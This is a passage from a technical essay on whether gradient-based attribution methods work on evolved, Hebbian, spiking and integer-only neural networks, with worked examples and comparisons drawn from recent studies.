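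The training rule may not be the reason for this difference, because the networks also played differently. In Seaquest, the networks trained with the evolution strategy, the genetic algorithm and A2C all dived to the bottom and shot fish until they ran out of oxygen, while Ape-X found a more sophisticated strategy. A2C would be a better comparison than Ape-X because it uses gradient descent but plays like the evolved networks.

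These findings concern representations, meaning the patterns in a network's weights and activations, and provide little information about derivatives. Gradient-based tools can work perfectly on a network with jumbled filters. In a linear network, for instance, every first-order estimate is exact however irregular the weights look.

One method in the study did use inference-time derivatives. Such and colleagues generated images that strongly excite chosen neurons, much as Simonyan and his co-authors had done for image classifiers. They say the method could be applied to any of the algorithms, but they used it only on DQN and Rainbow, both trained by gradient descent. Even these two differed in Seaquest, where the image for one of Rainbow's outputs seemed to show the seabed and the submarine's location, while the images for DQN's outputs were not interpretable.

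Two further tests by Such and colleagues give indirect evidence about smoothness. When they added noise to the game frames, networks that learn actions directly, including the evolved ones, lost a smaller share of their scores than the others. This comparison is hard to interpret because the others started from higher scores. Such and colleagues also added noise to the convolutional weights, expecting the evolved networks to cope best because their training involves such perturbations. They found no clear overall trend, though A2C and IMPALA were the most robust.

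So there is no sign that the evolved networks are unusually sensitive to small changes in their input. But a game score is a crude measure of sensitivity, because a network may choose the same actions while its derivatives vary widely.

### Picbreeder networks

On Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, evolution produced networks that were more regular than their gradient-trained counterparts. Each Picbreeder network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns its colour, so running the network at every pixel draws one picture. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. The evolutionary algorithm NEAT then mutated the parents' weights and sometimes added units or connections.

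In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a network of the same design from random weights until it drew a practically identical skull.

Because the inputs are positions in a picture, a hidden unit's activations can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures were symmetrical from an early stage, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes, the mouth and the overall shape. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

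The two networks also responded differently to changes in single weights. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues selected examples that showed each network at its best and released the full set for others to check. They call the gradient-trained network's disorganised pattern a fractured entangled representation and the evolved network's organised pattern a unified factored representation.

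The lack of a fixed target may matter more than the lack of gradients in producing Picbreeder's regular networks, so they don't establish a general difference between evolution and gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and often kept pictures because they looked interesting. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, and later networks inherited it. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT without human selection to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks needed many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were also fractured.

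Gradient descent can also produce more regular representations if the loss is changed. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activations, and added a term to the first network's loss that favoured activations that were easy to reconstruct. On a Picbreeder butterfly, the hidden units followed the picture's symmetry better than those of a network trained without the term. The same method cut the number of training steps a small transformer needed to generalise on modular division more than tenfold.

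Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether regular networks are easier to modify. Their simplest case is the function y = |x|. A person can build a ReLU network for it in which one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. If further training on positive inputs changes that weight, the slope on the negative side changes to match. A network trained from scratch usually has no such weight, so adjusting the positive side can spoil the negative side.

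In one study, researchers repeatedly trained each network on part of its input range, first towards a variation of the original function and then back again, and measured how much this damaged its output on the rest of the range. Hand-built networks and networks from Picbreeder forgot substantially less than gradient-trained ones. The advantage depended on variations that suited the network's structure, since large or incompatible changes could break it.

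This is good evidence that training-time gradients can work well on networks whose weights came from human selection or were set by hand. The units in Picbreeder networks apply smooth functions such as sines, sigmoids and bell curves, so inference-time derivatives exist too. But the experiments measured forgetting, and a derivative that is useful for changing weights may not be accurate enough to explain an output.

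The pictures of hidden units also don't show which network is better suited to gradient-based tools. Integrated gradients would not distinguish between two networks that drew exactly the same skull, because the method is implementation invariant. Attribution patching would reveal internal differences, but its estimates can be poor even when the representation is orderly. Suppose a unit represents left-right symmetry by computing exp(−x²), which has the same value at x and −x. Its slope at x = 0 is 0, so the first-order estimate of the effect of moving to x = 2 is zero, but the activation actually falls from 1 to 0.02.

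### Evolution strategies and GRPO in a language model

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. One, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The other, an evolution strategy, scored 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model at each step. After training on arithmetic puzzles, the two fine-tuned models had similar accuracy but very different weight changes.

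| | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Length of the weight change | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Share of weights almost unchanged | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| Stable rank, a measure of how many directions the change uses | 1,100 | 60 |

Most of the evolution strategy's movement was random drift. In directions that don't affect the score, nothing guides the updates, so the perturbations add up to a random walk. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the squared length of this walk is about α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d is the number of weights, T is the number of steps and N is the number of perturbed copies. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the predicted length is 86.6, almost exactly the measured length.

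Such drift could affect derivatives, because the training score constrains only some features of the function. The earlier example with 5x2 shows that an input derivative can change while the classifications stay the same. The drift did change the model's behaviour on other tasks. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolved model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. But the evolved model did better on a test of following instructions.

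The drift might equally have little effect on attributions. A length of 87 spread over 4 billion weights is about 0.0014 per weight. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two models in different proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals, so no region of bad weights separates the two solutions. Both models started from the same network, which gradient descent had already trained, so the comparison concerns fine-tuning. It covers weights, outputs and accuracy but not attributions.

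### An experiment on training rules and attribution

None of these comparisons between training rules checks attribution scores against the measured effects of interventions. Srinivas and Fleuret made such a check with their pixel deletions, but all their networks learned by gradient descent. Extending it to other training rules would test the objection about smoothness directly:

1. Train one architecture with a usable derivative by backpropagation, an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a Hebbian rule, with several runs of each.
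2. Choose networks with similar performance, and make a copy of each with random weights as a control.
3. Compute integrated gradients and attribution patching scores on the same inputs, using the difference between two logits as the output.
4. Replace the same pixels and activations in each network, and measure how much the output actually changes.
5. Compare the errors between training rules with the errors between runs of the same rule.

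The measured effects provide the same standard for every network, including one with poor derivatives. The comparison should include the size of the errors as well as the correlation between estimates and effects, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true effect.

Moving each activation a quarter, half and then all of the way to its replacement value would also help identify the cause of the error. If the cause is curvature, the error at a quarter of the way should be about a sixteenth of the error at the full change. A large error that persists for tiny changes would suggest a different problem, such as a derivative that leaves out part of the forward computation.

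Researchers could do part of this with existing networks. Such et al. released networks for 55 Atari games, including versions saved when they reached human-level scores. The networks trained with A2C, the evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm are the natural ones to compare, because they all have one output per action and share the same main layers. For the Hebbian comparison, researchers could compare SoftHebb with a backpropagation-trained network of the same design.

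The experiment should also include gradient-trained networks with different loss terms, like the four that Srinivas and Fleuret trained. If the tools' errors vary more among those networks than between gradient-trained and evolved ones, the training rule matters less than the loss. If the errors are consistently larger on evolved and Hebbian networks than on gradient-trained networks that perform equally well, the objection is right, and analysts should rely more on direct interventions for evolved and Hebbian networks.

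## Spiking, integer-only and discrete networks

An experiment that compares training rules needs networks with usable derivatives. Spiking networks, integer-only networks and networks that make all-or-nothing choices lack them, regardless of how they got their weights. To explain such networks, researchers have to use a substitute for the derivative or do without one.

### A neuron that fires or stays silent

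A spiking neuron has an internal voltage that rises with its input and leaks away over time. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a pulse, or spike, and the voltage drops. A simple version in discrete time steps is

u_t = 0.5 · u_(t−1) + x_t − s_(t−1)

s_t = 1 if u_t > 1, otherwise 0

where u is the voltage, x is the input and s is the spike. Half of the voltage leaks away at each step, and a spike lowers the next voltage by 1.

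Suppose the voltage starts at 0 and the input is 0.8 at each of two steps. The voltage is 0.8 after the first step, which is too low for the neuron to fire. Half of that remains at the second step, so the voltage becomes 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the neuron fires. If the input is 0.6 at each step, the voltage reaches only 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the neuron does not fire. Lowering both inputs by 0.2 therefore changes the spike output at the second step from 1 to 0.

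The derivative does not show this. The voltage at the second step is 1.5 times the input, so its slope with respect to the input is 1.5. The slope of the spike with respect to the voltage is 0, so the chain rule gives a derivative of 1.5 × 0 = 0. This is correct for small changes in the input, because the neuron fires at the second step for every input between about 0.67 and 1.

### Training through a spike

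To train such a neuron by gradient descent, programmers replace the zero slope with a surrogate gradient during the backward pass. One common choice is 1/(1 + |u − 1|)², which is 1 at the threshold and falls off on both sides. At a voltage of 1.2 it is about 0.69. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a slope of 1.04, so lowering the input by 0.2 should change the spike by −0.21. The true change has the same sign but is almost five times as large.

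The network in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different curve, 0.3/(1 + (πz)²), where z is the distance from the threshold. The designers tuned the curve's height and width to suit their network. In the example above, this curve would give a predicted change of −0.06 instead of −0.21, so the estimate depends on a training setting as well as on the finished network.

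The prediction also depends on implementation details, such as how the backward pass handles the reset after the first step. Treating the reset as a constant gives −0.21, while backpropagating through it with the same surrogate gives −0.11.

Such rough slopes can still train a network. Suppose the input is a weight w = 0.6, so the neuron does not fire, and the target is a spike at the second time step. With the loss (s − 1)²/2, the true gradient is zero and w would never change. The surrogate at a voltage of 0.9 is 0.83, which gives a gradient of −1.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises w to about 0.72, the voltage reaches 1.09 and the neuron fires. The surrogate slope implied that this update would raise the output by only 0.15, but the output rose by 1. The error did not harm training because the update only had to go in the right direction, but an attribution method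 also needs the size of the effect.

In deeper networks, even the direction of the surrogate gradient can be wrong. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a network with two hidden layers and finds that steep surrogates make the gradient larger and turn it away from the true one. The analysis replaces spikes with smooth units so that a true gradient exists for comparison, and its authors expect spiking networks to behave similarly.

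*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) relates surrogate gradients to neurons with escape noise, which fire at random with a probability that rises smoothly with the voltage. For a single neuron, a surrogate of the right shape is the exact derivative of that probability. But the trained network usually runs without the noise, so the derivative describes a different neuron from the one the analyst wants to explain.

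### Why surrogate attributions don't add up

*Noisy group neurons with synchronous resetting for high-performance spiking neural networks* (2026) uses the term "fictitious spike" for the smooth curve whose slope is the surrogate. Integrated gradients with surrogates adds up the slopes of this curve and so measures how much the fictitious spike rises. For the neuron above, with a baseline input of 0, the results are:

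| Input | Change in the real spike | Attribution with surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.41 |

The attribution is too low when the neuron fires and too high when it doesn't.

In a larger network, the surrogate slopes may not be the gradient of any smooth function. Suppose a spike s multiplies a value v, and s is 1 when the voltage u is above 1 and 0 otherwise. If u rises from 0 to 1.5 and then v rises from 0 to 1, the first change has no effect because v is 0, and the second raises the output by 1. If v rises first, it has no effect because s is 0, and the surrogate slopes for the rise in u add up to 0.83. A true gradient would give the same total in either order. The totals differ because the slope with respect to v uses the real spike, while the slope with respect to u uses the smooth spike implied by the surrogate.

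Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) measured the resulting gap in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*. They trained small spiking transformers on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using neurons with the same threshold and leak as in the example. The networks classified 64.4% of test images correctly. When they ran integrated gradients on the pixels with surrogate slopes, the sum of the attributions differed from the change in output by a median of 24%. Using more points would not necessarily close this gap, because the surrogate slopes cause it.

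### Attribution methods built for spiking networks

The first attempts to explain spiking networks avoided derivatives. In *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, Kim and Panda (2021) first tried Grad-CAM with surrogate gradients and found that its heatmaps of early layers hardly distinguished one region from another. They blamed approximation errors that accumulate from layer to layer. Their example maps and measurements of how much the values varied between pixels show that the maps were smooth, but not that they were wrong.

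Their alternative, the Spike Activation Map, highlights neurons that fire in quick succession, because closely spaced spikes are more likely to make the next neuron fire. If a neuron fires at time t, its score is

N(t) = Σ exp(−γ(t − t′))

where the sum runs over its earlier spikes t′ and γ sets how quickly they stop counting. With γ = 0.5, earlier spikes one and two steps ago give a score of 0.61 + 0.37 = 0.97, while spikes five and six steps ago give 0.13. Adding up the scores of all the neurons that fire at one image position gives the map's value there.

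The map needs only a forward pass, but it doesn't use the class score, so it is the same for every class and can't explain why the network chose "lion" over "dog". Kim and Panda checked it against Grad-CAM maps from a separate, non-spiking network. A close match shows that the map highlights plausible regions, but they didn't test whether the spiking network relied on those regions.

Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, added the network's weights. Their method, Temporal Spike Attribution, multiplies each neuron's score by its outgoing weights, multiplies these products across layers, and then multiplies by each class's predicted probability. For example, suppose an input neuron with score 0.6 connects by a weight of 0.5 to a hidden neuron with score 0.4, which connects by a weight of −2 to a class with probability 0.7. The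 attribution along this route is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × (−2) × 0.7 = −0.168. The calculation resembles the chain rule but uses recent spiking instead of slopes.

A second version also counts the times when a neuron did not fire, with a small negative weight. Absent spikes can determine the class, as in one test dataset where each class was a combination of two sensors being on or off. There, only the absence of spikes from the first sensor distinguishes "second sensor on" from "both on".

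Nguyen and colleagues also used recordings from sensors in two homes, where the network had to recognise activities such as sleeping or having breakfast. They switched the parts of the input with the highest attributions from active to inactive, or the reverse, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A faster fall gives a lower score, which indicates better attributions.

| Network | Spike Activation Map | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | With absent spikes |
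|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Middle | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 |
| Deepest | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

Counting absent spikes helped much more than adding the weights. Part of the advantage may come from the test, since flipping a silent sensor makes it active, and unusual combinations of active sensors could disrupt the network's output anyway. The Spike Activation Map was also designed for images. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more work for deep networks, where multiplying many numbers smaller than 1 makes the attributions shrink and alternate in sign.

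Logic offers a stronger guarantee for networks whose units are all binary. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, translated a network trained on MNIST into logical formulas and used automatic solvers to find abductive explanations, each a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. If a neuron fires when at least two of its three inputs are on, and it receives on, on and off, the explanation is that the first two are on. Kar and colleagues show that their explanations never contain a completely irrelevant pixel, which SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values, does not guarantee. The computation such solvers need can rise steeply with the size of the problem, so success on small digit images doesn't mean the method will work on large networks.

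*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) uses correlations between neurons in consecutive layers to study how information flows. This method also needs no derivatives, but a correlation alone doesn't show that one neuron affects another.

Sotero and colleagues' thermal integration comes closest to integrated gradients. It first randomises the network's spikes and attention links but keeps them on about as often as in the normal run on that image, so they carry no other information about it. It then restores them gradually, one image patch at a time, and credits each change in the output to the patch just restored. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the randomised network's output and the normal one.

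Sotero and colleagues compared the methods by deleting patches in order of importance and measuring the probability of the predicted class. They deleted each patch by making it black, blurred or grey. They also ran similar tests that inserted patches. The table shows scores from two of the six tests, where lower is better, and the mean rank among ten methods over all six. The numbers of runs follow from their settings.

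| Method | Runs per image | Black patches | Blurred patches | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients with surrogates | 64 forward and backward | 0.196 | 0.408 | 6.61 |
| Blacking out one patch at a time | about 64 | 0.196 | 0.392 | 6.61 |
| Shapley sampling, black patches | about 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.390 | 4.39 |
| Shapley sampling, blurred patches | about 1,000 | 0.208 | 0.204 | 3.28 |
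| Thermal integration | about 13,300 | 0.168 | 0.370 | 3.33 |
| Random scores | – | 0.404 | 0.568 | – |

Shapley sampling removes patches in many random orders and averages the effect of each. It did best when the test removed patches the same way it does, so its scores partly reflect that match. Thermal integration never ranked below fourth. It takes a lot of compute, but a version that restores each patch in a single step scored almost as well with about 1,040 runs. Integrated gradients with surrogates did much better than random scores despite its gap of 24%.

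### Exact derivatives of spike times

One objection is that spiking networks have exact derivatives. In a continuous-time model, a neuron fires at a definite moment, which usually shifts smoothly when the input changes. Algorithms such as EventProp use this to train spiking networks with exact gradients instead of surrogates.

A neuron with a constant input I has voltage I · (1 − e^(−t)) at time t, so it reaches the threshold of 1 and spikes at time ln(I/(I − 1)). For I = 2, the spike time is 0.693 and its derivative with respect to I is −1/(I(I − 1)) = −0.5. Raising I to 2.1 makes the spike come 0.047 earlier, compared with the 0.05 estimated from the derivative.

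The derivative is undefined at the point where a spike appears or disappears. As I falls towards 1, the spike comes later and the derivative grows without limit. Below 1 the voltage never reaches the threshold, so there is no spike time to differentiate. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings* likewise distinguishes exact gradients, which exist for the timing of existing spikes, from surrogates, which can also guide changes that create or remove spikes.

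An attribution path can cross such a point even if the output is differentiable at both ends. Suppose the spike raises the voltage of an output neuron by 1, this voltage then decays as e^(−t), and the analyst reads it at time 1. With a baseline of I = 0 there is no spike and the output is 0. With I = 2 the output is 0.74. Along the path, the spike first appears when I is about 1.58, and the output jumps to 1. As I rises further, the spike comes earlier and has longer to decay, so the output falls to 0.74. The derivatives along this path are exact wherever they exist, but they integrate to −0.26. Integrated gradients would therefore give the input an attribution of −0.26, although the input raised the output by 0.74. The difference of 1 is the jump, which needs a separate term of the kind that Merrill and colleagues add for decision trees.

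Exact spike times also don't help if the output is the number of spikes, because shifting spikes in time doesn't change the count. They don't help either if the network runs in discrete steps, as most simulations do, because the spike time is then a whole number. In the first example, the neuron either fires at step 2 or doesn't fire.

### A language model evolved in whole numbers

Integer-only networks have steps too, but usually many small ones. Sarkar and colleagues used only integer arithmetic to train a recurrent language model that reads text one character at a time. Its weights are 8-bit integers, so each has 256 possible values. The model has no activation functions, and its only nonlinearity is clipping, which replaces any result outside the 8-bit range with the nearest value inside it.

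The model was trained from scratch with an evolution strategy and compared with a transformer of the same depth and width. The transformer used 32-bit real numbers and learned by backpropagation.

| | Evolved integer model | Transformer trained by backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss, bits per byte | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| GPU-hours | about 180 | 1 |

GPU-hours are given relative to the transformer. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and guessing all bytes with equal probability would score 8. The evolved model reached 3.40 with a population of 1,048,576 perturbed copies and did much worse with a population of two.

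The experiment shows that a language model can learn without a usable derivative at any stage, but the comparison doesn't show that evolution is generally better than backpropagation. The two models have different architectures, and the transformer learned by plain stochastic gradient descent on batches of only 16 sequences. Language-model developers normally use larger batches and optimisers such as Adam.

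Gradient-free training also removes a reason to keep the forward computation differentiable. Backpropagation requires operations with useful derivatives, or surrogates for those that lack them. An evolution strategy requires neither, so Sarkar and colleagues could choose operations that run efficiently on hardware. Here the training method affected whether gradient-based tools work, but only by allowing a different forward computation.

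An analyst might ignore the rounding. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 5, divides by 16 and rounds down. Inputs of 10, 11, 12 and 13 give outputs of 3, 3, 3 and 4. Without rounding, the slope is 5/16, or about 0.31, which gives a predicted rise of 0.94 between 10 and 13. This is close to the actual rise of 1, but the slope is a poor predictor for single steps, where the output changes by either 0 or 1. The version without rounding may therefore be a reasonable guide to one unit over large changes.

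A version without rounding may not be a good guide to a whole integer network, because the rounding errors can accumulate. An evolution strategy also scores the actual integer network, so it can find weights that depend on rounding, as it did in Foerster's network. There seems to be no published comparison between the evolved language model and a version without rounding.

In another experiment, Sarkar and colleagues converted a 7-billion-parameter language model from real numbers to 8-bit integers. Immediately afterward, it couldn't solve any of the unseen school mathematics problems in their test. They then used an evolution strategy to bring its predictions closer to those of the original, after which it could solve some of the problems again. Derivatives of the original model would have been easy to compute, but they would have described a model with abilities that the converted one had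 lost.

### Hard selection and sampled words

The transformers of Sotero and colleagues replace graded attention weights with threshold attention, in which a link between two positions is open if its score exceeds a threshold and closed otherwise. The derivative can pass through the information carried by an open link, but it is zero for the score that opened the link. A saliency map might therefore show what information the network used from a patch but not why it attended to that patch. Attribution graphs with frozen attention have a similar limitation, but it comes from the analyst's choice rather than the forward computation.

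Sampling creates a similar gap in text generation, because each sampled word becomes part of the language model's later input. An analyst can hold the generated text fixed and differentiate the score of its last word, but this omits any effect the prompt has on that score by changing the earlier generated words.

Suppose a model's first word is "yes" with probability 0.6 or "no" with probability 0.4, and a later metric is 10 after "yes" and 0 after "no". The average metric is 6. A small change to the prompt that raises the probability of "yes" by 0.01 raises the average by 0.1. But if the first word is fixed as "yes", the metric stays at 10, so the derivative is zero.

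The analyst can recover the missing effect by multiplying the metric by the derivative of the sampled word's log-probability and averaging over many samples. For "yes" the product is 10 × 0.01/0.6, which occurs 60% of the time, so the average is 0.1. Such estimates are correct on average but noisy. Sotero and colleagues derive such a formula for their network's random units, but in practice they compare runs that use the same random numbers, which reduces the noise.

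### Substitutes for the missing derivative

We can test each substitute on the spiking neuron from the start of the section. When the input falls from 0.8 to 0.6 at both steps, the true change in the second spike is −1.

| Substitute | What it measures | Estimated change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | The slope of a chosen curve | −0.21, or −0.26 averaged over the change | One backward pass per slope |
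| Random smoothing | The slope of the average output under noise | −0.36, or −0.53 averaged over the change | Many forward runs |
| DeepLIFT | The ratio of the changes between two runs | −1 | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Patching | The output after an actual replacement | −1 | One run per replacement |
| Fitted stand-in | The slope of a smooth imitation | −0.31, or −0.61 averaged over the change | Training, then one backward pass per slope |

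Random smoothing here adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the voltage. The stand-in is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−10(u − 1))). Less noise or a steeper sigmoid would bring the averaged estimates closer to −1 but also shrink the slope at 0.8 towards 0.

An analyst can use random smoothing without knowing where the steps are, but it needs many runs. The analyst adds random noise to all the inputs in one run, subtracts the same noise in a second, and estimates the slopes from the difference between the two outputs. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates the error of this estimator for network weights, assuming that the output is linear over the range of the noise, and the same calculation applies to inputs. With d inputs and N pairs of runs, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For 64 image patches, reducing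 the error to about 10% of the gradient's length takes 6,500 pairs, or 13,000 runs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it takes about 15 million pairs.

DeepLIFT gets the example right because it uses the change across the step. The spike changes by −1 when the voltage changes by −0.3, so the ratio is 3.33. Multiplying this by the voltage's slope of 1.5 and the input's change of −0.2 gives −1. But the ratio can become very large when the voltage changes only slightly. Suppose one input raises the voltage by 0.502 and another lowers it by 0.5, so that the voltage rises from 0.999 to 1.001 and the neuron fires. The ratio is 1/0.002 = 500, and the two inputs receive attributions of 251 and −250. The total is correct, but the individual attributions greatly exaggerate how much each input matters. They also depend on how the network is implemented, as the comparison of DeepLIFT with integrated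 gradients showed.

Patching measures an actual effect and works on any network, although the result depends on the replacement. It can also miss inputs that can substitute for each other. If a neuron fires when either of two inputs is on, and both are on, replacing one at a time doesn't change its output. Shapley sampling handles this by also replacing them together, which is one reason it needs many more runs.

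A fitted stand-in has a true gradient, so integrated gradients works on it without any gap, but the stand-in may not behave like the original. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) studies methods that smooth an ordinary image classifier to get clearer explanations, and finds that the smoother version represents the original less faithfully. The problem is likely to be worse for a network of step functions. A transcoder is a more limited stand-in, since it replaces individual blocks and records its errors.

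A common way to make a spiking network is to train an ordinary ReLU network by backpropagation and copy its weights into spiking neurons, whose firing rates then approximate the ReLU activations. For example, a neuron that doesn't leak, with a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.32 at each of 10 steps, receives 3.2 in total and fires three times, a rate of 0.3. Over 500 steps, the number Kim and Panda used for their converted networks, the neuron's rate would be within about 0.002 of the input. An analyst can then use the ReLU network as a differentiable stand-in for the spiking one. Its derivatives should be informative about the firing rates, but the analyst still needs to compare some predictions with actual runs of the spiking network.

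### In what sense the tools fail

Gradient-based tools can run on spiking networks, and with surrogate gradients their results are informative. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (2023) adapted saliency maps and integrated gradients to spiking networks for images and recordings of hand gestures. In tests that removed or added pixels and spikes, the adapted methods identified the important ones with much less computation than methods that treat the network as a black box. The good deletion scores that Sotero and colleagues found for integrated gradients also suggest that these results are informative.

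The exact derivative is correct but zero through every spike, so it doesn't show what would happen if a neuron started or stopped firing. Surrogate gradients give non-zero values, but integrated gradients computed with them are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output. An analyst can use these attributions to choose which inputs or neurons to examine first, and then measure their effects by patching.

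A ReLU network trained with ordinary backpropagation can be converted into a spiking network with the same weights, apart from some rescaling. Integrated gradients works normally on the ReLU network but fails on the spiking copy, because the exact derivative through the spikes is zero. The failure therefore comes from the forward computation and not from training.
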